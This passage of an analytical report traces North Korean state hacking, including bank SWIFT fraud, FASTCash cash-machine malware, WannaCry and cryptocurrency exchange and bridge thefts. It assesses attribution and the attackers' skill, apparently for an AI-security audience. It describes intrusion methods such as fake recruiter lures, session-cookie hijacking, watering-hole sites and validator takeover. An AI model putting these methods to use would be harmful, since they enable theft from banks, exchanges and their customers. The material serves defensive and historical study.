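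Most of the larger figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), an indictment made public in February 2021. It charged Park Jin Hyok again, along with two other programmers, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. The department's accompanying press release, *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted...*, contains the most quoted figure, more than $1.2 billion in attempted thefts from banks between 2015 and 2019. The total for all the schemes in the indictment, including cryptocurrency theft and extortion, is more than $1.3 billion.

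The bank total can be checked against the places the press release lists. The hackers tried to steal about $7 million in Vietnam, $951 million in Bangladesh, $60 million in Taiwan, $110 million in Mexico, $14 million in Malta and $104 million in Africa, or roughly $1.25 billion in all. Bangladesh Bank accounts for three quarters of that. At the other five banks, the hackers tried to steal almost $300 million and, on the public evidence, kept well under $20 million.

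The indictment includes transfers that the hackers ordered but did not profit from. It lists the $104 million from the African bank among the transfers that the hackers "conducted", although Shields had already reported that the receiving banks returned the money, and about €2 million in transfers from the Vietnamese bank, although TPBank said it had lost nothing. When prosecutors announced the charges, the German broadcaster DW noted that it was unclear how much the hackers had stolen, since banks had halted or reversed some of the thefts. DW also cited an estimate by United Nations experts that North Korea had made $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The known bank thefts could account for only a small fraction of that.

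The evidence that one group was behind the thefts is strong for some banks and weak for others. At Bangladesh Bank, the hackers installed NESTEGG with a 24-character password they had chosen. Investigators found traces of the same password at the African bank and at another bank in Southeast Asia. A password that a foreign agency had found in a separate North Korean break-in shared 21 consecutive characters with it. As far as the FBI could tell, nobody had published the password, so coincidence or copying is very unlikely. There is no comparable public evidence for Ecuador.

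### FASTCash

The hackers also stole from banks through cash machines, in a scheme the US government named FASTCash. When a customer uses another bank's cash machine, the machine sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. A server there checks the PIN, balance and daily limit, and replies with an approval or a refusal. The machine pays out if the request is approved.

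The indictment describes how the hackers broke into a bank, found the computers that handled these requests and installed malware written for that bank's system. The malware watched for requests from particular cards and approved them itself, bypassing the bank's checks. Accomplices with copies of those cards could then withdraw cash even if the accounts were almost empty. American agencies warned in October 2018 that accomplices in one such theft had withdrawn cash in more than 30 countries at the same time.

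On 27 October 2018, cash machines paid out about $6.1 million in withdrawals that BankIslami, in Karachi, appeared to have approved. Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American money launderer, agreed to plead guilty in the United States and admitted to organising crews in the United States and Canada that laundered money stolen in 2018 from BankIslami and from an Indian bank, almost certainly Cosmos. His admission is valuable evidence because he appeared in court, unlike the three North Korean defendants, who never have.

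Stealing through cash machines has an advantage over SWIFT fraud because nobody can recall banknotes. But each machine holds a limited amount and dispenses it in small withdrawals, so stealing even a few million dollars takes hundreds or thousands of transactions and a large crew, whose members each want a share.

### FireEye's study of APT38

The American security company FireEye, whose investigators had worked inside several of the robbed banks, published the fullest account of the thieves, *APT38*, in October 2018. The report treats them as a separate group within the North Korean program, with its own targets and specialised tools, though the group shared programmers with the units that spied on defence companies. By FireEye's count, the group had broken into more than 16 organisations in at least 11 countries since 2014 and had tried to steal more than $1.1 billion.

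The hackers stayed inside a victim's network for an average of 155 days, and in one case for 678. FireEye compares these long stays to spying. The hackers recorded keystrokes, watched which employees used the SWIFT computers and read the bank's own monitoring data. The first break-ins, from February 2014, ended without any attempt to steal, which suggests the group was learning how banks worked. From November 2015 to the end of 2016, the group was inside at least nine banks, at various stages of preparation, which helps explain the wrong user name in Dhaka.

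FireEye attributed 26 unpublished malware families to the group. The group's programmers adapted the tools to each victim. For one bank, where staff read SWIFT records as PDF files, they wrote a version that removed the false transfers from the files as staff opened them. When one victim's antivirus software began to detect one of the group's programs, the hackers came back and installed new versions of that program and a second one, and the software did not detect either new version.

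The group's methods of breaking into banks were usually less impressive. In the cases where FireEye could tell how the hackers got in, they had used an outdated web server or infected a website that bank employees visited. The largest of these website campaigns started in October 2016 on the site of Poland's financial regulator. Hidden code there checked each visitor's internet address and infected only those on a list, mostly banks. Shields found the same method in Mexico and in another Latin American country. Polish banks discovered the infection in early 2017, apparently before the hackers had stolen anything. One of the group's tools for such sites contained three exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw, but the software's maker had fixed those flaws months before the Polish campaign.

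FireEye also reprinted a post that a North Korean operator made on a hacking forum on 4 December 2015, a few days before the theft in Vietnam. The operator wanted to buy a "silent doc exploit", a document that would infect a computer without warning its user. A unit with its own stock of zero-days would have had little reason to buy exploits on a public forum, though one post cannot show what the whole program possessed.

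On RAND's scale, these operations look closer to OC4 than DarkSeoul did. The group could keep several long intrusions going at once, write software for a specialised financial system and arrange for people in other countries to collect the money. It was much better at breaking into banks than at writing convincing transfer orders. In the Bangladesh case, it made careless mistakes, including badly formatted orders and a misspelled charity name.

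FireEye's view that sanctions motivated the thefts is plausible, but it relies too heavily on dates. Sanctions in March 2013 cut North Korea off from bulk cash and foreign banks, and the group's first known operation began eleven months later. FireEye also suggests that new sanctions in September and December 2017 may have hastened the attempts in Taiwan and Mexico, each of which came a month later. If the hackers usually spent five months in a bank's network, they were probably in both banks before those sanctions passed. The sanctions could have affected when they tried to take the money, but probably not their decision to break in.

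After a theft the hackers often destroyed the evidence, and sometimes much of the bank's network with it. They deleted logs and their own tools, then used a wiper that made computers unable to start, as they had in South Korea in 2013. In one case they disabled close to 10,000 workstations and servers and cut off the bank's telephones. They also planted false clues, including badly translated Russian phrases and ransomware they had not set up to collect a ransom. In announcing FireEye's study, Fraser, O'Leary and colleagues (2018) stress that the destruction regularly followed the thefts. The hackers probably wanted to gain time, since a bank that is rebuilding its computers is slower to chase its money.

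How much the group kept is less certain than how much it tried to steal. Insurance Journal's *North Korean Hackers Tried to Steal $1.1B over 4-Year Period* (2018) puts the amount stolen at more than $100 million, while a FireEye researcher told reporters it was "hundreds of millions". The public cases up to then total about $120 million, even including Ecuador and India, which FireEye could not confirm. The higher figure would require thefts that banks have not disclosed. Such thefts are possible, since banks dislike admitting these losses and FireEye warned that it did not know of every victim, but outsiders cannot verify them.

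### Why the bank thefts faded

SWIFT at first stressed that its own network was intact, then began to tighten its customers' security. In April 2016, PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that SWIFT had acknowledged several cases of false messages sent from banks' own workstations and had released a software update. The next month SWIFT announced a security programme that led to compulsory rules for every bank on the network, such as separating the SWIFT computers from the rest of the office and requiring more than a password to log in. Banks had to declare whether they complied, and SWIFT could report those that did not to their regulators. By September 2016, SWIFT could cite a bank where the updated software had exposed the intruders before they sent any orders.

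These rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the hackers sent false orders from banks in Taiwan, Mexico, Chile and Malta after SWIFT had launched the programme. Small banks in poor countries were slow to comply, and a determined intruder who had months to work could get round some of the rules.

The bigger change was that after the Bangladesh theft, banks knew what to look for and acted faster once the hackers had sent the order. A SWIFT transfer arrives in an account at another bank, which can freeze the money or send it back until somebody withdraws it. The banks that received the African bank's $104 million returned all of it, Far Eastern recovered nearly everything, and Bancomext lost none of its $110 million. The thieves needed accounts in false names, opened months ahead, and accomplices who could empty them within a day or two. They also needed a place where the money could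 no longer be traced, such as a Philippine casino, but the Philippines extended its money-laundering law to casinos in 2017.

Large thefts were the hardest to complete because bank employees phoned to check transfers big enough to matter to a government. Smaller thefts, such as the $10 million taken from Banco de Chile, could succeed but took just as many months to prepare. FireEye predicted in 2018 that these failures might push the group towards new ways of raising money. The group was already stealing cryptocurrency, whose transfers no bank can reverse.

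In August 2020 American agencies warned that North Korean hackers had resumed stealing from banks that February, after a lull, through fraudulent transfers and cash-machine thefts. No bank theft publicly attributed to them since 2016 has brought in as much as the Bangladesh Bank theft.

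## The WannaCry worm, 2017

While some North Korean hackers were robbing banks, others were trying extortion. Their program, WannaCry, was ransomware, which locks a computer's files by encrypting them so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The hackers demanded $300 in Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency, from each victim and doubled the ransom after three days. In May 2017 they combined WannaCry with a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. Within a day it had reached about 150 countries.

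### Three versions in four months

WannaCry had been in use for three months by then, but few people had noticed. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* dates the first known attack to 10 February 2017, when the hackers infected more than 100 computers at one organisation within two minutes. They had already broken into its network and run a version of Mimikatz, a common tool that extracts passwords. A second program then tried those passwords on other machines and copied WannaCry onto every one it could get into.

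From 27 March the hackers attacked at least five more organisations, in different countries and industries. Symantec reconstructed one of these attacks, in which the hackers installed a backdoor and stole passwords minutes later. They returned after three days to scan the network, and mapped it in detail two days after that. When they put WannaCry on the first machine, they misspelled the file's extension so that it could not run by accident, then corrected it when they were ready.

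| | February 2017 | March and April 2017 | May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Stolen passwords | Backdoors, then stolen passwords | EternalBlue, with no password needed |
| Where it could spread | Inside one network | Inside one network | Across the internet |
| Known victims | One organisation | At least five organisations | More than 200,000 computers |

The versions were nearly the same except in how they spread. Shields found similar passwords inside all three, and the ransom notes from the spring and from May both named "Messi" as their author. According to the notes' metadata, someone spent 156 minutes editing the spring note and four editing the May one.

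### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

EternalBlue is an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in Server Message Block, the system Windows computers use to share files over a network. An attacker could send a vulnerable computer specially made messages and run a program on it without a password or any action by the user. The NSA kept the flaw secret for several years so it could use it for spying.

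In 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Some American intelligence officials think it has ties to Russia. The North Korean hackers released their worm just over four months after the Shadow Brokers first offered the exploit for sale:

- On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered to auction files that, as the NSA knew, included the exploit.
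- On 14 March Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw in the versions of Windows it still supported. The NSA had warned the company.
- On 15 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.
- On 18 and 21 April a researcher at RiskSense, an American security company, wrote about it on a blog. On 9 May the company published its own reconstruction, so that security testers could check their clients' systems.
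- On 12 May the hackers' worm began to spread.

emptywheel's blog post *In Media Res* (2018) describes the January offer and faults the FBI for leaving it out of the complaint against Park. The omission matters because the offer explains why Microsoft released its update a month before the leak.

The hackers seem to have followed the researchers closely. Shields found that someone using a North Korean internet address visited the RiskSense researcher's blog on 23 and 26 April and again on 10, 11 and 12 May. BAE Systems concluded that the programmers had probably copied part of RiskSense's code into the worm. If so, they did not have to work out the NSA's tool themselves, because RiskSense, which was trying to help defenders, had published much of that work three days before the attack.

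Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, rejected that criticism at a White House briefing in December 2017, saying the U.S. government tells companies about almost 90 percent of the flaws it finds.

### How the worm spread and how it stopped

Each infected computer tried every address on its local network. It also generated random internet addresses, and when one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses too. A computer was vulnerable if it lacked the March update and accepted file-sharing connections. One exposed machine could let the worm into a whole office, even if the other machines were not reachable from the internet.

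Before doing any damage, the worm tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut itself down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the name in the code and registered it about seven hours after the first infections. New copies of the worm then got an answer and stopped. Files already encrypted stayed that way, but organizations in North America, where the worm had not yet spread as far, gained time to install the update.

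Hutchins suspected that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Researchers often run suspicious programs in closed test systems that answer every web request, so an answer from a site that does not exist would suggest that researchers were studying the worm. The programmers erred by using one fixed name that anyone could buy.

Estimates of the number of infected computers range from over 200,000 (National Audit Office, *Investigation*, 2017) to 300,000 (British Foreign Office, 2017). Renault and Nissan halted production at some factories, and the worm also infected the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, FedEx and the German railways.

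The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and many of the others shut down email and other systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, although activity across all trusts did not change significantly.

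The hackers had not targeted hospitals. Every infected NHS organisation was running either an unpatched version of Windows or one that Microsoft no longer supported, and properly managed firewalls would have protected them anyway. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent urgent warnings in March and April. Before the attack it had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

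### Ransom and damage

By early August 2017 about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000, or roughly one payment for every 600 to 900 infected computers. Estimates of the worldwide damage are rough, ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars to the $4 billion suggested by Cyence, a company that models cyber risks. The British government's estimate for the NHS alone, which Computer Weekly reports as £92 million, is several hundred times the ransom income. It includes £73 million for restoring data and systems.

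Poor design kept the income low. Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address so the criminals can see who has paid, but WannaCry used the same three addresses for everyone and had no automatic way to match a payment to a computer. The program could unlock files if it received the right key, but the few victims who got their files back had to contact the hackers with proof of payment. People stopped paying once they heard that it did not work.

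### Money, accident or sabotage

The Foreign Office saw WannaCry as an attempt to evade sanctions. The NSA's analysts apparently agreed, since Concord Monitor's *NSA links cyberattack to Pyongyang* (2017) describes the worm as a flawed attempt to raise revenue. The hackers' use of earlier versions supports this, because from February to April they were running ordinary extortion, one organisation at a time. They also wanted the proceeds. Although Jake Williams, the founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, said in June that no exchange would accept such traceable money, in July and August the hackers moved the ransoms from the spring and May versions through exchanges and converted them to Monero, a cryptocurrency that is much harder to trace.

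This may help explain the three shared addresses. With half a dozen victims, an operator could have matched payments to computers by hand, and the hackers may have kept that payment system when they turned the program into a worm.

In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, Williams argued that the worm had escaped from a test, citing the shared addresses and the shutdown check, which accepted any successful reply. North Korean programmers had previously required cryptographic proof before their programs trusted a server, and the same precaution would have kept Hutchins from triggering the shutdown. Williams claimed to be "100 percent sure" that the hackers had never meant to release this version.

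The dates make an accidental release plausible. The hackers had only three days to work with RiskSense's published code, and they barely changed the ransom note. A worm that searches the internet at random is also easy to release by mistake, because it can escape from a single test machine with an outside connection. But a team that rushed out an unfinished program on purpose would have left the same mistakes in the code. Nobody has published direct evidence of an accidental escape, so Williams is too certain that one happened.

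Bossert told reporters that the attack was "meant to cause havoc and destruction" and that the money was a side benefit, because hackers who wanted money would have unlocked the computers of people who paid. Bad design explains the failure to unlock them equally well. These hackers had been writing wipers for years, and attaching one to the worm would have been simpler than managing keys and payments. They also made no political threat. As The Cipher Brief's *Did Pyongyang Unleash WannaCry Worm* points out, Russia and China were among the countries hit hardest, and North Korea had little to gain from harming its neighbours. Sabotage is the least convincing of the three explanations. WannaCry was most likely a money-making program that got out before it was ready, through haste or by accident.

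### Who the governments blamed

Ten days after the attack, Symantec said that Lazarus was very probably responsible but that the campaign looked more like ordinary cybercrime than the work of a state. Symantec's Vikram Thakur suggested in Fortune's *Experts Say It’s ‘Highly Likely’ North Korea Was Behind the WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) that members of the group might have been moonlighting or might have left government service.

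In June the NSA concluded in an internal assessment, with "moderate confidence", that the Reconnaissance General Bureau was behind the worm. Its evidence included internet addresses in China that the bureau had used before. An allied agency had also found a prototype of WannaCry at a bank outside the West. The security writer Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, and in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (2017) he asked to see more of the NSA's evidence.

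The United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea on 19 December 2017, with support from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible. Bossert cited links to earlier North Korean tools, servers and working habits, and said some of the evidence had to stay secret. According to The Hill's *WH*, Bossert also said American intelligence pointed to an order from Kim Jong Un.

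The security company Cybereason disagreed, arguing in *Breaking the mold* that North Korea was unlikely to be behind the worm because nothing in its earlier hacking or foreign policy resembled such an attack. That is a fair objection to the idea that Kim planned a worldwide attack, but a much weaker one if the hackers released the worm too early. The shared code and login records in the 2018 complaint have since made it hard to doubt that the Lazarus programmers wrote WannaCry.

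It is still unclear whether anyone in Pyongyang ordered the release. The visits to the RiskSense blog came from inside North Korea. The state watches internet use closely there, so a private scheme is less likely. But the visits do not show what the hackers' superiors had approved, and the American government has never published the intelligence about Kim. Britain later imposed sanctions on Chosun Expo, Park's employer, for supporting the attack.

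### What the leaked exploit added to the hackers' ability

Earlier in the spring, the hackers had to spend days inside each network. The leaked EternalBlue exploit let them spread the program without stealing passwords or copying it by hand, and four weeks after the leak they were infecting computers on every inhabited continent. Until then their operations had looked like OC3 or OC4 on RAND's scale, and no public evidence shows that they could have built such an exploit themselves. Michael Sulmeyer, a cybersecurity specialist at Harvard, concluded that "you don't have to be the best in the business" to cause widespread disruption.

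The hackers showed some skill in recognizing the leak's value, following the research on it and quickly combining other people's code with their ransomware. But the leak helped anyone competent enough to use the code. In June 2017 the hackers behind NotPetya, a destructive program aimed mainly at Ukraine, also used EternalBlue, in an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia. WannaCry's reach is therefore poor evidence of how far North Korea's own research had advanced.

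The exploit was also much less useful by the time the hackers had it. While only the NSA knew of the flaw, there was no update to fix it, so EternalBlue worked even against well-maintained computers. By May, Microsoft's update was two months old, and the worm could infect only machines whose owners had neglected to install it or could not. It would have been little use against a company that updated its systems promptly, as a developer guarding valuable model weights presumably would.

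Using such a tool well also takes more skill than having the code. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years, while the hackers drew the attention of every large security company within hours and gave computer owners an urgent reason to install the update. Stealing a closely guarded file would depend on staying unnoticed for weeks or months. These hackers had done that inside banks, so they may have been able to use the exploit quietly, but they did not do so with WannaCry.

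The timing of the leak limited the damage more than anything the hackers did. If the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in January instead of offering it for sale, North Korea would have had a working zero-day against most of the world's Windows computers without having to discover it. Another leak could come at a worse time, and AI tools have since become another way for hackers to gain abilities they didn't develop themselves.

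## Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges and networks, 2017 to 2024

In February 2017, North Korean hackers stole about $7 million from Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. Computer Weekly's *North Koreans add Mac OS to cryptocurrency-stealing malware attacks* describes this as the first known North Korean cryptocurrency operation. The WannaCry worm brought in about $140,000 that May, and in July the hackers stole about as much as they had in February. In 2022 they took more than $500 million from the makers of an online game.

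### Why cryptocurrency suited the hackers

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or ether exists only as entries on a blockchain, a public list of transfers copied across many computers. Each coin is recorded at an address, a long string of characters. The owner moves it by signing a transfer with a private key, a secret number that goes with that address. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid, but they cannot check who made it, so a thief who copies the key can spend the coins.

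A signed cryptocurrency transfer becomes final within minutes. Unlike a SWIFT payment, it doesn't pass through a second bank that could stop it, and a thief in Pyongyang can receive the coins directly.

Most customers leave their coins with an exchange, a company that holds the keys and records each customer's balance in its own database. An exchange keeps some keys in a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet to pay out withdrawals quickly, and ideally keeps most offline in a cold wallet. It can also use a multi-signature wallet, which requires signatures from several keys, for example three out of five, to release coins. A thief then has to steal several keys or trick several people.

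Bridges concentrate even more money in one place. Blockchains cannot read each other's records, so someone who wants to use ether on another blockchain deposits it with a bridge, which issues matching tokens there. The bridge releases the ether when the user returns the tokens. Molly White, an American writer on cryptocurrency, compares the tokens to casino chips, which are worth little if the cashier has run out of money.

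Governments also supervised exchanges much less closely than banks. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, did not tell countries to regulate them until June 2019. Stolen coins are also hard to recover. Anyone can follow them from address to address on a public blockchain, whereas SWIFT payments are not public, but it is hard to find out who controls an address and then stop that person from spending the money. United Nations experts were therefore only partly right when they wrote in August 2019, in a passage quoted by Rappler, that thefts from exchanges were harder to trace than bank thefts.

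### The first exchange thefts, 2017 to 2019

The table lists the largest thefts of the period and who has publicly blamed North Korea for each.

| Victim | Date | Value when stolen | Who blames North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bithumb, South Korea | February and July 2017 | About $14 million | UN experts |
| NiceHash, Slovenia (apparently) | December 2017 | $75 million | US prosecutors |
| Coincheck, Japan | January 2018 | About $530 million | Disputed |
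| Unnamed exchange | April 2018 | $250 million | US Treasury and prosecutors |
| Upbit, South Korea | November 2019 | $48.5 million | US prosecutors, South Korean police |
| KuCoin, Singapore | September 2020 | About $280 million | Private analysts and, without naming KuCoin, UN experts |
| Ronin, the network of a game company | March 2022 | About $540 million | FBI |
| Harmony's Horizon bridge | June 2022 | $100 million | FBI |
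| Atomic Wallet, Alphapo and CoinsPaid | 2023 | $197 million together | FBI |
| DMM Bitcoin, Japan | May 2024 | $308 million | FBI, Japanese police |
| WazirX, India | July 2024 | About $230 million | US, Japanese and South Korean governments |

South Korean exchanges were the first targets. The UN Panel of Experts (2019), which monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council, reported that North Korean hackers had attacked Bithumb at least four times, including thefts of $31 million in June 2018 and $20 million in March 2019. Youbit, a smaller exchange, lost $4.8 million in April 2017, then lost 17 percent of its assets that December and closed. The Panel linked the Youbit thefts to North Korea because the tools and code resembled those used in earlier attacks on South Korean defence targets. The hackers got in through deceptive emails and infected websites, as they had at the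 banks.

By the end of 2017, North Korean hackers were also stealing from companies outside South Korea. The 2021 indictment of the three North Korean programmers includes the theft of $75 million from a Slovenian company, apparently NiceHash, according to The Block's *U.S. prosecutors charge North Korean hackers with stealing more than $100 million* (2021). It also includes the theft of $24.9 million from an Indonesian company in September 2018.

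In April 2018, North Korean hackers stole $250 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group*, an employee of the exchange downloaded malware from an email, which gave the hackers remote access. The private keys to customers' wallets were on the exchange's servers, and the hackers used them to move the coins. They took three times as much as they had from Bangladesh Bank, without having to forge payment orders or hide printouts as they had there. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), an industry study, seems right to judge that the early exchange thefts required relatively little skill, because the victims lacked cold storage, multi-signature wallets and proper monitoring.

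The evidence that North Korea carried out the Upbit theft has grown stronger over time. In 2020, American prosecutors said the hackers had used infrastructure in North Korea. In November 2024, South Korean police said they had confirmed North Korea's role from IP addresses, the movement of the stolen coins and a North Korean expression found in the evidence.

### The dispute over Coincheck

On 26 January 2018, thieves took about $530 million worth of the cryptocurrency NEM from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange, which had kept the coins in a hot wallet without multi-signature protection. Within days, South Korean intelligence told lawmakers that North Korea might be responsible. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts the theft as North Korean without comment, as the security company Group-IB did in 2018.

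In June 2019, however, the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that investigators had found Mokes and Netwire, two programs that experts associated with Russian-speaking hackers, on Coincheck employees' computers. Anyone could buy either program, so the finding does not rule out North Korea. But no government has published evidence that connects North Korea to the theft, and American prosecutors did not include the theft among those they announced in 2020 and 2021. The evidence is too weak to count the money in North Korea's total.

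The early totals depend heavily on whether they include Coincheck. Carnegie Endowment (2019) cites a UN finding of at least five successful North Korean attacks on exchanges in 2017 and 2018. According to the U.S. Treasury, the UN experts estimated cryptocurrency theft at $571 million. Group-IB had published the same figure for five exchange thefts, of which Coincheck accounted for about $534 million and the other four for less than $40 million. However, Group-IB's list did not include the $250 million theft of April 2018, which became public only in 2020.

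### AppleJeus: the fake trading programs

In August 2018 Kaspersky found North Korean malware in an Asian exchange's network, inside a cryptocurrency trading program. Kaspersky's *AppleJeus* (2018) also describes a version for Apple computers, the first its researchers had seen from Lazarus.

*MAR-10322463-1.v1* (2021), a technical study by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains how the trick worked. The hackers invented a company, Celas Limited, and emailed the victim in its name to recommend its program, Celas Trade Pro. The company had a professional-looking website in the name of "John Broox" of Chicago. The site had a valid security certificate, but of a type that proves only that the buyer controls the web address. The installer also had a valid digital signature, so there was no obvious reason for Windows to warn the user.

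The trading program worked, because the hackers had adapted it from QT Bitcoin Trader, a free program whose code anyone can copy. The malicious part was a separate file named Updater, which the installer added. Updater closed at once unless it was started with the instruction "CheckUpdate", which the installer supplied, so an analyst who opened the file alone would not have seen what it did. When it ran, it listed the programs on the computer, encrypted the list, disguised it as an image file and sent it to the Celas website. The hackers could then decide whether to pursue the victim. If they did, the website sent a second program. In the known case, the victim's computer ended up with FALLCHILL, a tool that gives the hackers full remote control.

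This design protected the hackers' better tools, since only victims of interest received them. Hackers patient enough to build a company and a working product could also reach people who would have ignored a strange attachment.

The hackers kept using the method after Kaspersky exposed it. The U.S. Department of Justice lists nine such programs that they developed between March 2018 and at least September 2020, including Union Crypto Trader and Ants2Whale. In August 2020 they used one of them, CryptoNeuro Trader, to steal $11.8 million from a financial company in New York, and the FBI later seized about $1.9 million of that. According to MeriTalk, American agencies said in early 2021 that the group had targeted organisations in more than 30 countries in a single year. CISA's *TraderTraitor*, a 2022 warning about similar programs, describes how the hackers usually spread from the first computer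 through the company's network, steal private keys and send fraudulent transfers.

Security companies still call the hackers behind these programs AppleJeus. In 2024 the group used a zero-day in Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome browser, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. It is not publicly known whether North Koreans found the flaw or bought it.

### KuCoin, September 2020

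KuCoin was a large exchange with offices in Singapore. In late September 2020, thieves emptied its hot wallets of about $280 million in Bitcoin, ether and many smaller cryptocurrencies. The company said the thieves had obtained the private keys.

Unlike the victims of the other large thefts, KuCoin recovered most of the money. Many of the stolen coins were tokens issued by small companies that could freeze or replace them. KuCoin's chief executive said in November 2020 that the company had recovered 84 percent of the stolen assets, partly in this way. Token transfers may not be final, as Bitcoin and ether transfers are, so thieves have a strong reason to exchange tokens quickly.

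The KuCoin thieves tried to launder the stolen coins through decentralised exchanges, which are programs that run on a blockchain and swap one cryptocurrency for another without asking for anyone's name. Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed the theft to Lazarus based on how the thieves moved the coins. In early 2021 UN experts described a $281 million theft from an unnamed exchange in September 2020 and said their preliminary analysis strongly suggested North Korean links. The sum and month match the KuCoin theft. Nobody has been charged, and the public evidence consists mostly of laundering methods that other thieves could copy. North Korea is the most likely culprit, but the evidence is weaker than for the Ronin or DMM Bitcoin thefts.

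### Ronin, March 2022

*Axie Infinity* is an online game in which players collect and trade digital creatures. It had 2.7 million daily players in November 2021, and some people in Southeast Asia earned a living from it. Its developer, Sky Mavis, had built a separate blockchain, Ronin, for the game, and a bridge connecting Ronin to Ethereum, the blockchain that carries ether. Thousands of computers helped run Ethereum, but Ronin relied on nine, called validators. The bridge released money when five of the nine signed, and Sky Mavis ran four of them.

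Early in 2022, people who claimed to represent another company approached Sky Mavis staff and encouraged them to apply for jobs. The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto* (2022), which relied on two anonymous people with direct knowledge, reports that a senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews with the company, which did not exist, and received an extremely generous offer in a PDF file that contained spyware. Sky Mavis has confirmed only part of this. Its account, Ronin's *Back to Building*, says that employees received constant deceptive messages on social channels and that the hackers got in through one employee, who no longer works there.

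North Korean hackers had used this approach before. In late 2018 they offered a job on LinkedIn to an employee of Redbanc, which connects Chile's cash machines. They held a full interview over Skype in Spanish before asking the employee to download malware, the UN Panel of Experts reported.

From the engineer's computer, the hackers worked their way into Sky Mavis's systems and took control of its four validators, which left them one signature short. They got the fifth from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a community organisation that supported the game. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the hackers used it through a Sky Mavis server that handled players' transactions free of charge.

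On 23 March the hackers forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency whose issuer redeems each coin for a dollar. Nobody noticed until 29 March, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, as Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* reported. Sky Mavis admitted it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

Reports value the stolen coins at either $540 million or $625 million because ether rose in price between the theft and its discovery. The lower figure is their value at the time of the theft, and it is more than six times what the hackers got from Bangladesh Bank.

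On 14 April the FBI blamed Lazarus and the Treasury put the hackers' address on its sanctions list. Sky Mavis repaid users with its own money and $150 million from a funding round led by Binance. It also began adding validators and, according to Fortune (2022), told users that it would require eight of nine signatures instead of five. Requiring more signatures would have helped, but the main weakness was that an intruder in one company's systems could obtain five signatures that were supposed to be independent.

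The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* rates the Ronin theft as medium in sophistication. The hackers did not break any encryption or find a flaw in the blockchain, and even OC3 attackers can usually trick an employee. Finding the forgotten permission took more skill, because the hackers had to understand Sky Mavis's systems, possibly better than some of its staff did. According to the report, the first investigators of at least five large exchange thefts suspected an inside job because the thieves knew so much.

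The FBI blamed the same hackers for the theft of $100 million from another bridge, Harmony's Horizon, that June. In 2023 they moved on to payment companies and a wallet maker. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack as Losses Surge* (2024) puts the losses at $100 million for Atomic Wallet, $60 million for Alphapo and $37 million for CoinsPaid.

### DMM Bitcoin, May 2024

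The hackers who stole from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, first targeted Ginco, a Japanese wallet software company. The FBI, the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre and Japan's police published this account in December 2024, after an investigation by a national cyber unit and the Tokyo police.

In late March 2024 a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. The hacker sent a link to a Python program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, disguised as a pre-employment test. The employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page, and the hackers gained access.

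About two months later, the hackers used the employee's session cookies to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. Websites store these files in the browser to keep a user logged in, and anyone who copies them can appear to be that user. In late May the hackers probably used that access to alter a genuine transfer request from a DMM employee. As a result, 4,502.9 bitcoins, worth $308 million or about 48.2 billion yen, went to wallets that the hackers controlled.

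In the statement quoted by The Record, the agencies described the last step as only "likely", a word many summaries leave out. They did not explain how the altered request got past DMM's checks, or exactly what the DMM employee saw. Their account of the earlier steps is more detailed and probably rests on data from Ginco's systems. Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Alert* also names TraderTraitor, so two governments support the attribution.

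At Ronin the hackers had stolen enough signatures to forge withdrawals. At DMM they apparently changed a transaction already on its way to approval, so they did not need to steal the exchange's keys. They also reached DMM through a supplier, as they later did at Bybit in 2025. TraderTraitor often approaches several employees of one company at once, according to The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024), so a company may have to rely on every one of them to refuse.

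DMM Bitcoin never recovered as a business. As Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは* (2024) notes, it later announced that it would close.
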